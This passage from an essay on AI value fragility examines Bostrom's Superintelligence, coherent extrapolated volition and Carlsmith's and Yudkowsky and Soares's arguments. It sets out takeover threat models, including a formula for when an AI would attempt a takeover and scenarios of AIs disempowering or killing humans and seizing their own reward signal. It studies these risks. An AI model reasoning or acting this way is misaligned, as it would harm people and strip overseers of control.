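The objection has become stronger since 2014, because developers no longer have to write a goal in code and hope that they have covered everything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living human tumours so that it can run more trials. The paper also reports asking GPT-4o, a language model that was far from the best available, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. GPT-4o said no, because the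 point of curing cancer was to save lives. This is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had that power, since a badly motivated AI could give the same answer. But it shows that a system can take account of far more than the literal words of its instructions.

The machines in these examples, like the paperclip machine, have completely wrong values rather than slightly wrong ones. Bostrom gives good reason not to put a superintelligence with a simple goal in charge, but we need a further argument to conclude that its goal must be almost perfect.

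### Infrastructure profusion

An AI could also kill its programmers while pursuing exactly the goal they wanted it to have. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It converts the Solar System into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, because the harm comes from what the AI builds to reach its goal rather than from the answer itself.

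A more modest goal would not solve the problem. Suppose an AI only has to make at least a million paperclips, and assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure. It makes them, counts them, and is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. More computers and more checking can raise the expected value by at most one millionth. But the AI values nothing else, so even a gain that small is better than stopping.

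Other limits have similar problems. If we ask for exactly a million paperclips, the AI stops making them but can go on counting them forever. If we accept any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, it still can't be completely certain that the number it has made is in that range. We could tell it to choose any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, but the first such plan it thinks of might be one that uses the whole Solar System. Bostrom argues that it is much easier to believe we have solved this problem than to solve it, though he does not claim it is insoluble.

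Suppose we add a penalty of 0.001 for human extinction to the million-paperclip goal. This is far too low a value for humanity, a thousandth of what the AI assigns to its paperclips. But the extra certainty the AI could gain by killing everyone would add at most 0.000001 to its utility, a thousandth of the penalty. Even a badly underweighted concern for human life can therefore be enough to save people when omitting that concern would not, which fits the formal results on omitted goods. The AI might still imprison everybody, because the goal doesn't penalize loss of freedom.

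*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on this part of the book, includes a comment suggesting a similar fix, which is to ask the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argues that if the AI can't understand the second half of the request, we have no reason to think it can understand the first. This seems reasonable for a system that learned what both halves mean from human language. But making even ten paperclips changes the world a little, so the AI needs some idea of which changes matter to people, though it doesn't need to agree with them about everything.

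The same post quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asks why a clever robot would want to depose its masters or massacre bystanders. That is a fair question about robots that seek power for its own sake, but the Riemann machine would harm people without wanting to dominate them, because it needs more computers and they are in the way.

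Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the Earth's small size doesn't give an AI a reason to leave us alone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to pay. The comparison also shows how little generosity living people would need, since an AI with even a very weak desire to keep them alive might leave the gap.

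### Mind crime

Bostrom's remaining example, mind crime, takes place inside the AI's computations. To learn about human psychology, a superintelligence might simulate people in such detail that the simulations are conscious. It could create trillions of them, run experiments on them and delete them once they are no longer useful. It might also blackmail someone outside by threatening to mistreat simulated people. Bostrom says the result could be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any in history.

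Mind crime need not affect people outside the computer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that it isn't a malignant failure in Bostrom's sense, because it doesn't stop actual humans from living their lives and could easily happen more than once. Under the present-lives standard it does no harm, with two possible exceptions. Some of the simulations might be copies of living people, and some philosophers would say that what happens to your copy happens to you. Living people might also be horrified to learn what was going on.

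Many people who dismiss the cosmic future would still object to mind crime. They might think that we have no duty to create happy people, but that it is wrong to create someone and then torture them, because the tortured mind exists and its life is bad for it. This view is broader than the present-lives standard, but it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers either, since creating and torturing even one mind would be wrong.

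### Sorting the errors

The table below considers a powerful AI that gets everything right except for one omission.

| What the goal leaves out | Present-lives standard | Long-run human standard | Cosmic standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to survive | Disaster: everybody dies | Disaster: there are no later generations | Small loss if other minds flourish instead; near-total loss if not |
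| People's control over their own lives | Disaster, unless only pleasure matters | The same, in every generation | The same, wherever there are people |
| Novelty | Anything from dull to disastrous | Worse, because the monotony never ends | Near-total loss, if Yudkowsky is right |
| The consciousness of future minds | No loss, unless the AI replaces living brains | Disaster if unconscious machines replace our descendants | Near-total loss |
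| The best use of distant galaxies | No loss | No loss | Near-total loss |

The first row shows that the cosmic standard is not simply a stricter version of the present-lives standard, because some errors are worse by the present-lives standard. If the AI kills everyone and then fills the galaxies with wonderful lives, the deaths hardly count by the cosmic standard, since eight billion lives are a negligible fraction of 10^58.

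An AI could also cause a disaster without killing anyone, by taking away people's autonomy. It could keep everybody healthy and comfortable while deciding where they live, whom they marry and what they are allowed to read. Some people might even prefer this, but most of us would regard it as terrible for humanity, regardless of how many people could live in the future.

The harm from leaving novelty out of an AI's goals depends on what the AI does to people who get bored. If it gives them the same pleasant day over and over, they will be miserable within weeks. If it also removes their capacity for boredom, they won't complain, but it will have made a change they would have refused. A milder version, in which nobody writes new music but everyone can still listen to the old, would be a pity for people alive now but much worse if it lasted a million years.

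If an AI's goals are wrong about the consciousness of future minds, it could kill people alive today, so longtermists aren't the only ones with reason to worry about this error. Suppose the AI offers to move living people into computers so that they never have to die. If it doesn't care whether the new versions have experiences, it could kill everyone who accepts and replace them with copies that have no experiences but still express gratitude.

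Only the last row is safe to ignore under the present-lives standard, and only if the AI's plans for the galaxies don't involve the Earth. For the other rows, someone who cares only about people alive today still needs the AI to get certain things right. These are only some of the things humans value, and considerable error in how much weight the AI gives some of them may be tolerable.

### Whether the AI would take over

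All these disasters require the AI to have control, and a flawed goal doesn't automatically make it seek control. Carlsmith lists five factors that affect whether an AI would try to take over:

- Non-takeover satisfaction is how much the AI values the best outcome it can get without taking over.
- Ambition is how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
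- The chance of success is its own estimate of how likely its favourite plan is to work.
- Aversion to failure is how much it dislikes the worlds in which it tries and fails.

We can combine these factors on one scale. Suppose the AI values its ideal world at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If B is the value of its best peaceful option, C is how much its aversion to the means of taking over lowers the value it places on success, and p is its chance of success, then it will try when p × (1 − C) is greater than B. Real AIs may not weigh their options this neatly, particularly if some of their motives work more like rules, but the formula is good enough to show what matters.

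Suppose a human-run world gives the AI 99% of what it wants (B = 0.99) and the AI has no inhibitions (C = 0). It will then try to take over if its chance of success is above 99%. With a 99.9% chance, it expects 0.999 from trying and 0.99 from cooperating. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that when takeover is easy, an AI that is almost completely satisfied may still take over to get the last 1%.

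The last 1% of what an AI wants could include us. Suppose people let the AI have nearly all the resources it wants and keep only the Solar System for themselves. The AI would be 99% satisfied, but the small remainder it still wants would be everything that people alive today have.

An AI may value the human-run world highly and still do slightly better by its own values if it takes charge. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for takeover applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term values, because it too could probably run things a little better than we do. If takeover is easy, value fragility explains why we would dislike the result, but not why the AI takes over. Exact values would protect people only if they made the AI a good ruler or included a strong objection to ruling people without their consent.

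The calculation changes a lot if takeover is hard. With a 95% chance of success, the AI that gets 99% of what it wants from us won't attempt a takeover. If it also values a failed attempt at −1 instead of 0, it needs a chance above 99.5%. And if it dislikes the lying and killing required enough for C to be 0.02, it won't try even when success is certain, because 0.98 is less than 0.99. Small inhibitions can therefore protect people, provided the AI is already nearly satisfied.

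If an AI has no inhibitions, gets only 10% of what it wants from a human-run world and values a failed takeover at 0, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 10%. It could get so little because fragility applies to its values as well as human ones, so it may see a future optimised very hard for human values as nearly worthless. Fragility therefore helps explain why an AI would attempt a takeover even when success is unlikely. The danger to living people then comes partly from the AI's view of the distant future, even if those people don't care about that future themselves.

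One response is to make cooperation more attractive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended preferences to hunger, which is fairly easy to satisfy and becomes dangerous mainly when people can't get food by legitimate means. Similarly, an AI that wants something its developers could easily provide is a threat if the best way to get it is to escape their control. Giving the AI what it wants raises B without correcting its values. This works less well if the AI wants more of something than any developer could supply.

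### One open-ended preference

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will probably want something of that kind. They outline their reasoning on the book's website, in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* (Sable is the AI in the book's fictional scenario). As AIs become more intelligent, they will increasingly take the initiative and pursue their own ends. Their preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what any human intended. Those small differences will be enough to make them prefer a world without us, if they can get one.

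The last step needs defending, since the AI that likes green tea differs slightly from us and would presumably be happy to have us around. Carlsmith quotes the book's argument that an AI with a huge mix of complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended. If so, the whole mix is open-ended, because the AI can always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy.

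Suppose an AI has 100 preferences, and each has an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, meaning that it has no natural limit. The chance that at least one is open-ended is then 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Real preferences wouldn't be independent, and nobody knows the right percentage, but it's plausible that at least one would be open-ended.

The argument still needs a reason why an open-ended preference would be bad for people on Earth when there is so much matter elsewhere. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page on the book's website, compares our position to that of chimpanzees. People have plenty of space without destroying chimpanzee habitat, but they can take both, so they do. An AI would give up very little by leaving us alone, but it would still give up something, and it would need a reason to do so.

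An AI with so many preferences might well care about humans at least a little, since the "at least one" argument seems to work as well for kindness as it does for greed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target". They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts happen to appear in their training data. This is a reasonable worry, since an AI could care about people the way a collector cares about butterflies. But it calls for precision in how the AI cares about people. If the AI had a modest concern of the right kind for living people, they might be fine even if it were wrong about nearly everything else.

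One of Carlsmith's two objections to the argument from open-ended preferences is that it assumes AIs will have many different alien motives, when an AI might care about only one thing, such as some strange version of reward. I don't think this should reassure living people much, because a single motive can be open-ended too. Bostrom's example is an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. Even then, the AI need not lose interest in the world, because it could always build another backup system to protect the signal.

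Carlsmith's other, more important objection is that an AI with some ambition may still not try to take over, because its inhibitions and its fear of failure may outweigh the ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that the AI is so dominant that it has almost nothing to lose by taking over. In the formula, this means p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, so any open-ended preference is enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't assume such dominance, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help people make later systems safe.

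*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point about human beings. Money would help its author achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we have to show that an AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to it.

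Inhibitions only help if they cover the routes to power that are available to the AI. An AI that hates lying might find a way to take over without telling a lie, and the more routes it has, the more likely it is that one of them violates none of its scruples. It also has less reason to fear failure as it gets stronger. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled. The answer will presumably differ between AIs, and Carlsmith's reply is much more reassuring about a system that people could probably stop than about one they couldn't. He describes relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power as extremely dangerous, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. He hopes for a corrigible AI, which would accept correction even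 though its values were imperfect.

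## Why Bostrom proposed indirect normativity and coherent extrapolated volition

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that engineers know how to give a machine any final goal but may be unable to correct the machine once it is running. He asks which goal they should choose.

Bostrom writes, "Clearly, it is essential that we not make a mistake in our value selection," which is about as close as he comes in the book to demanding perfect values. But he immediately asks how anybody could hope to avoid mistakes, and he spends much of the chapter looking for a goal that would work even if we made some.

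### The argument of chapter 13

We can set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its final goal would then settle the future.
2. Our present beliefs about what is right, what is good for us and even what we want are partly wrong.
3. If we install those beliefs as the final goal, the mistakes in them may be permanent.
4. A superintelligence would be better than we are at finding such mistakes.
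5. So we should give it a way of working out which values to pursue, instead of a list of values.

Bostrom describes the stakes in cosmic terms, because a dominant machine's goal would determine what happens to everything humanity could ever reach. His reasoning is just as strong if the machine rules only the Earth, because it would still determine whether and how eight billion people lived.

Bostrom argues from philosophy and history that our moral beliefs are partly wrong. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. In medieval Europe, respectable people enjoyed watching political prisoners being tortured to death. Parisians were still burning cats for fun in the sixteenth century, and slavery was lawful in the American South until the 1860s. Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that ours is the first generation free of moral error.

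Even someone who had found the right theory would have to fill in the details. Hedonism, for example, is the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. Bostrom lists questions that a hedonist would still need to answer, and he thinks a wrong answer to any of them could be catastrophic. If there were ten such questions, and we had an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, our chance of getting them all right would be 0.7^10, or about 3%.

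Which questions matter depends on whose welfare we count. For example, hedonists must decide whether pains and pleasures can cancel out, and whether "higher" pleasures such as poetry should take priority over "lower" ones such as beer. An AI in charge of people's welfare would rely on the answers every day, so mistakes could spoil the lives of people now alive. Hedonists must also decide whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. A mistake about that might lead an AI to misuse a galaxy full of computers, but it would hardly affect anyone living in a body on Earth.

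The historical examples divide in a similar way. Slaves and tortured prisoners were alive at the time, so the harm is clear without considering future generations. The harm to the cats is harder to account for, because the present-lives standard counts only people. Under that standard, permanent indifference to animals would be a loss only to people who care about animals.

### Lock-in as a reason for precision

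Lock-in is a state in which nobody can still change the values that steer the future. Bostrom expects it because an AI has reason to protect its final goal, and a dominant AI would have the power to do so.

Suppose an AI's mistaken idea of a good life makes everyone's life 10% worse. If people can correct it after five years, someone with fifty years left to live loses the equivalent of half a year. If nobody can ever correct it, the same person loses five years, so permanence makes the mistake ten times as bad. For a population that stays on Earth for a million years, permanence makes it 200,000 times as bad. Settling other galaxies would raise that figure further, because a permanent mistake would also affect the people living there, whereas a correctable one would be fixed long before anyone arrived.

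Living people therefore have some reason to fear lock-in, and more if superintelligent medicine lets them live for a thousand years. But the argument depends mostly on later generations, who need not live in space.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) finds it plausible that an advanced AI would keep its final goal, but points out that nobody has proved it. He doubts that every sufficiently intelligent creature would discover an objective morality and adopt it, but he doesn't think we can rule this out. If AIs tend to abandon their goals, lock-in is less of a worry under every standard, but we also couldn't rely on a good goal to last.

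Permanence is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't follow that the values have to be exact. Indirect normativity is an attempt to stop mistakes from becoming permanent, rather than to avoid making any.

Indirect normativity relies on Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to them whenever feasible. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, according to which a highly intelligent machine need not have good values, because Bostrom uses the machine's intelligence only to answer a question, such as what people would want if they were better informed. The machine acts on the answer because its programmers gave it the goal of doing so.

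### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Bostrom's main example of indirect normativity is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. He decides to take A, but Yudkowsky would say his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who handed him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

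CEV extends this to everybody and to much harder questions. CEV is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. To estimate it, the AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs. It then predicts how their opinions would change if, say, they learned new facts, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. Since people change one another's minds, it also has to predict how they would interact.

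The AI takes account of what people want to want. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. If the AI can tell that Fred's real motive is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Predictions like these can fail. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability and "muddle" for self-contradiction. If Fred would refuse a banana whenever he had one and complain whenever he didn't, his volition about bananas is muddled. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who is supposed to have it. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as he looked in the boxes, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

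Where people disagree, the AI considers how strong and clear their wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might well stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the AI can't predict what people would want, it leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down.

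Bostrom uses cooking to answer the complaint that a blend of all the world's moralities would be revolting. Cultures have different favourite dishes, but they can agree that food shouldn't be poisonous. The AI could prevent poisoning and otherwise let people cook as they like.

Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of agreement. He thinks many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, which better information would remove, and that hatreds tend to cancel out across groups while goodwill adds up. This is possible, but anyone proposing CEV would need to hope for it. Carlsmith's discussion of reflection suggested that people might think for a very long time and still disagree.

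How much agreement we need depends on what we want the AI to do. Almost everyone would presumably agree that humanity should not be killed or kept in constant agony, and agreement on that would give living people most of the protection they need. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want "emergency first aid", not an AI that does humanity's work for it. Deciding what to do with distant galaxies would require far more agreement, or some way of dividing them up.

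CEV is also only a starting point, which Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic". It would first work out what code humanity would want to run, and the answer might not be CEV. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the collective volition would decide what the AI's own code should be, so it is not an external goal that an independent AI tries to satisfy. Two days after he first wrote the paper, he decided that even his rules about how much agreement to require might belong in whatever came after the initial dynamic. He worried that if the AI began by insisting on compromise, people might never escape the need to compromise.

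### Whose volition?

Yudkowsky would start with "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Bostrom mentions a similar option of starting with the adults alive when the AI is created. People who might live later have no vote, although they could outnumber the voters by dozens of orders of magnitude.

CEV still differs from the present-lives standard, because people who vote can care about others who don't. Most parents want their grandchildren to have good lives, and some people care about the whole long-term future. The AI would protect later generations if the living would want that after reflecting on it, and wouldn't otherwise.

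Yudkowsky says he is motivated by concern for both the six billion people then alive and a future that might contain octillions of lives. The future may seem to matter far more, he writes, but "we six billion carry the seed complexity", meaning that the living are the source of the values by which anybody would judge the future. That is why he consults them, though they may not be generous.

Bostrom worries that because an AI following coherent extrapolated volition acts only where there is broad agreement, a minority could block protection for animals or digital minds, and the result might be "morally rotten". Someone who accepts the cosmic standard should take this very seriously, because nearly all future minds might be digital, but someone who counts only people alive now has much less reason to object, since everyone they count has a say.

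Even so, having a say may not protect a living person. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights written into the initial dynamic. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and a future civilisation might be stuck with his mistakes.

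This argument seems stronger for someone who cares about the distant future than for someone who doesn't. Three mistaken rights might do immense harm if they lasted for a billion years. But many living people would probably accept three mistaken rights for the rest of their lives in return for a guarantee that nobody could vote to enslave them.

Yudkowsky's safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted result before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge can stop the project but can't edit the result. If the first attempt looks terrible, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three tries, because he thinks that with more they would just be choosing a future they liked.

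### What the rationales for CEV depend on

Bostrom counts seven arguments for CEV in Yudkowsky's paper and says three of them make much the same point, that no explicit set of rules would capture what we mean. Yudkowsky imagines a person with 245 drives and an AI with rough copies of ten. The AI would get those ten slightly wrong and ignore the other 235. This is the problem of omitted goods again, and it would arise even if only a single town were at stake.

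The argument from moral growth needs only a few decades, even though it sounds like the one of the other four most likely to need a long future. Moral progress can happen within a lifetime. Yudkowsky points out that in 2004 many people could still remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. Some of those people had ridden there themselves, and a moral code fixed in 1950 would have harmed them as well as their descendants. The argument does get stronger as the future gets longer, because fixing our moral code today would also lose whatever progress the next thousand years might bring.

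The next rationale is that programmers should not hijack humanity's destiny. A small team that created the first superintelligence could impose its own wishes on the world, and Yudkowsky thinks programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. This is an objection to tyranny, which would be bad even if it affected only the eight billion people now alive. Bostrom's version is that the project exposes everybody to an enormous risk without their consent, and that the only adequate compensation is a share of the benefits if things go well. Everyone now alive is owed compensation whether or not those benefits include other galaxies.

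CEV might also give people less reason to fight over the AI's starting values. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, neither of whom would accept a compromise on the education of girls. Both might accept CEV, because each is convinced that humanity would adopt their view if it were wiser and better informed. If CEV prevented a war, it would benefit people alive now.

This is a slightly odd basis for peace, since at least one of them must be wrong. Bostrom notices the difficulty when he discusses ratification, meaning human review of the AI's plans before it carries them out. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, could predict what the CEV machine would do and provide biographies of typical future people. This preview might reveal a disastrous bug, but it might also show the Taliban that his views would not prevail. On balance, Bostrom favours a preview, with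 a veto that the reviewer can use only a few times.

A vast future could make peace more or less likely. It gives ambitious people more to fight for, but it could also give every faction more than it could ever have won on Earth. Bostrom accepts that some motives for conflict would remain in any case. A selfish group could still try to exclude others from the vote, or attack a rival project because it didn't trust the code.

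The remaining rationale is that humanity should stay in charge of its own destiny. CEV allows for the possibility that we would prefer to make our own mistakes and have the AI intervene only when things go catastrophically wrong. The AI could help establish a world government and otherwise remain invisible if people would want that, and it should shut itself down if they would want it to do nothing. The desire to run one's own life doesn't depend on how many people will exist or how long humanity will last.

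It is less clear that CEV satisfies the desire to keep humanity in charge. It puts predicted versions of us in charge, and they can overrule the real ones. Yudkowsky says that our present decisions count for something, but may be overruled if our future selves would be horrified by them. He accepts that any good future will contain something that horrifies us, and gives as a possible example that "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not". People who would hate that might reasonably say that humanity was no longer in charge, however wise their extrapolated selves were.

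None of these rationales depends on humanity having a vast future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both mention stars and galaxies when presenting the rationales, but a person who expected humanity to stay on Earth for another two hundred years could accept all four.

### Moral rightness and the Milky Way

We could tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, rather than what people would want, and leave it to discover what morality requires. Bostrom calls this proposal moral rightness. If the AI concludes that there are no objective moral truths, it can fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

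The proposal has some advantages over CEV. Nobody has to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the AI won't do something odious just because humanity turns out to want it. "Morally right" and "more the people we wished we were" are both difficult concepts, but an AI that understood human language well might be able to grasp either.

Under a milder alternative, moral permissibility, the AI chooses from among the morally permissible actions one that humanity's CEV would prefer. People could then have nearly anything they want if morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, such as those on murder and torture, but they might have no choice if morality always requires the action with the best consequences.

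Bostrom illustrates the danger with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory is true and the AI knows it, the AI might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way of producing pleasure, so we would probably all die.

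The AI in this example is assumed to have exactly the right moral values and to pursue them perfectly. Yet people who care only about those now alive have as much reason to fear it as to fear the paperclip machine. So making an AI's values more accurate by the cosmic standard does not always make living people safer, and beyond some point it could get them killed.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep a preserve for ourselves, perhaps the Milky Way, and let the AI turn everything else into hedonium. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, and civilisations could flourish in ours for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

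Haggstrom doesn't see how keeping the Milky Way as a preserve could be moral. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so he thinks what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. If we keep the galaxy, perhaps 10^24 beings will thrive in it. If we give it up, there might be 10^45 even happier ones. Choosing the preserve would then be the most immoral act in history by a huge margin. He suggests that excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits sharing Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve, but thinks whether choosing it is moral is a separate question.

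This is a good objection if every possible being counts equally, because beings in Andromeda do not compensate those who never exist in the Milky Way. Bostrom could reply that he never claimed the preserve was morally permissible under the theory. He claimed only that someone who chose it might still care a great deal about morality, and a person willing to give up 99.999999999% of the universe for morality's sake presumably does.

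Their disagreement is about whether to measure a loss as a share or as a number. As a share, the loss from the preserve is at most one part in a hundred billion. But if we spread Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives evenly over a hundred billion galaxies, each galaxy has room for 10^47 lives, vastly more than the present population. Anyone who finds it intolerable to waste 1% of the endowment because of the number of lives involved should object to the preserve for the same reason. In this passage, at least, Bostrom judges by the share and is willing to give up a small part of the best possible future so that people like us can live.

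Bostrom also considers simpler instructions, such as telling the AI to take the nicest action. But "nice" can mean polite or fussy, so we would have to rely on the AI to understand the word as we intended and to care about that intention. The instruction then amounts to "do what I mean", and defining that means describing what we would have wanted under better conditions, which is roughly CEV.

### "Getting close enough"

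Bostrom asks for much less in the chapter's last part, "Getting close enough", than in its opening. He thinks it is generally wiser to minimise the risk of a catastrophic error than to try to get every detail right. He writes, "It is not necessary for us to create a highly optimized design." Instead, we need a reliable design that can recognise its own faults and gradually repair them.

The first of Bostrom's two reasons is that the cosmic endowment is so large that there is plenty to go around even if we waste some of it. The size of the future is therefore a reason to be more relaxed about small errors, though many readers would expect the opposite. This reason is sensible if we want enough resources for a splendid civilisation, but not if every unused star is a terrible loss.

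His other reason is that an AI that starts out approximately right may work its way to exactly the right goal. He compares this to landing in the right "attractor basin". A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl will roll to the bottom, so we don't need to aim it precisely.

The comparison works best for beliefs about the world. Suppose one AI starts with a 50% credence in some theory and another with a 0.1% credence, and both find evidence that is a million times more likely if the theory is true. The first becomes practically certain and the second about 99.9% confident, so their large initial disagreement almost disappears. But an AI that starts with a credence of zero will stay at zero whatever evidence it sees. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that can never believe that the universe is infinite. Such a machine might still be clever enough to take over the world.

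He is less optimistic about decision theory, the rules by which the AI chooses between actions. An agent that gives in to blackmail might benefit from adopting a policy of refusing, since nobody would then bother to threaten it. But if it realises this only after receiving a credible threat, the policy comes too late to prevent that threat.

For the final goal, Bostrom hopes that different versions of CEV would lead to the same utopia. If they didn't, he thought many of the results might still be "good enough to count as existential success". In 2004, Yudkowsky expected that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standards, and he didn't mind as long as they were nice places to live. He also wrote that the programmers should try their best to be perfect but "do not need to be perfect".

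Bostrom's remark about not making a mistake is better understood as part of an argument against specifying human values directly. These passages rule out the simplest reading of him, that we have to specify those values almost exactly before we switch the machine on.

But he hasn't given up on near-perfect values altogether. He hopes that the AI will eventually reach them, and that once it has repaired itself it will do as much good as if it had been perfect from the start. He doesn't say how close its initial values must be for this to work. Someone who doubts that the repair would succeed could accept everything he says about value fragility and still be very worried.

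### What must be right before the repair can start

An AI can correct its values only if it has some standard by which they count as mistaken. A paperclip maximizer doesn't regard its indifference to humans as an error. But an AI whose goal is CEV treats its current idea of what people want as an estimate that could be wrong, so better information about people gives it a reason to change its behaviour.

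But the goal has to refer to the right thing. Yudkowsky jokes that a programmer could write code that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves, and could call the result Fred's volition. Even if an AI running that code were extremely good at self-improvement, it would find better ways to interpret the leaves without getting any closer to what Fred wants.

Real mistakes would be subtler. For example, the AI might take people's volition to be whatever they would say after hearing the most persuasive arguments, and so study manipulation instead of reflection. It would be wrong about only one part of a long definition, but more research would make the mistake worse. Small mistakes of this kind matter at any scale because they affect the process that is supposed to correct other mistakes.

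Petersen (2016) is more hopeful in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that if a superintelligence has to learn its complicated final goals, it must also reason about them, and that this reasoning could be ethical. If so, a wider range of initial goals would lead to good outcomes than Bostrom assumes. It would help if the machine looked for reasons that other agents could share, but an AI can also reason carefully about how to make its goals consistent without considering whether they are good for anyone else.

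The AI must also avoid doing anything irreversible before it has found its mistakes. In considering whose volition to consult, Yudkowsky rejects an initial dynamic that gives each person his or her own wish, because people could move from a collective decision to individual ones but not back again. Bostrom has a similar worry about an AI that rewrites itself to use a bad decision theory before it has found a good one.

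Killing people is also irreversible, or at least we should assume it is. So the speed of the repair matters much more for people alive now than for the distant future. Suppose an AI causes havoc for a century, then corrects its values and looks after humanity's descendants very well for a billion years. Measured over humanity's long-run future, the bad century is about one ten-millionth of the total, but nearly everyone alive when the AI started might have spent the rest of their lives in misery.

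People who care only about the present can't rely on the AI getting its values right eventually. They need it to treat them decently from the start, while its idea of what they want is still rough. Bostrom thinks even a rough idea could help, since we can already guess that people would rather have rich and happy lives than sit in a dark room in pain. An AI that starts with a few such guesses, and avoids drastic actions where it is unsure, might be safe for living people long before it knows enough to decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

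## What astronomical stakes add to the case for precision

An AI that treats living people decently could still waste most of what humanity might have achieved. People who count every possible future life therefore have a reason to demand that an AI have better values than it would need just to treat living people decently.

If the value of the future is proportional to the resources used, and a good life counts equally wherever and whenever it is lived, then on Bostrom's figures an AI that wastes even a tiny share of those resources does more harm than anything that could happen to the eight billion people now alive. This holds even if his estimate of 10^58 lives has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. The expected number of lives is then still at least 10^46, and 1% of that is more than 10^34 times the present population.

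This argument doesn't need value fragility, since a loss of 1% is enough. But accepting it doesn't commit anyone to insisting on exact values. Suppose developers can choose between two designs. The first has a 90% chance of working and would then achieve 99% of the possible value. The second has an 85% chance of working and would then achieve all of it. If failure is worth nothing, the first design has an expected value of 89.1% of the maximum and the second 85%. Even with the whole cosmos at stake, precision isn't worth having if it makes an AI this much less reliable. It is worth having if it only requires something that matters little on a cosmic scale, such as more time.

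### How long to wait for better values

Stars are burning now with nobody using their energy, a loss Bostrom called astronomical waste in 2003. By much the same method as his later estimate of the cosmic endowment, he calculated that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, means the loss of about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Even with biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would be more than 10^13 lives a second.

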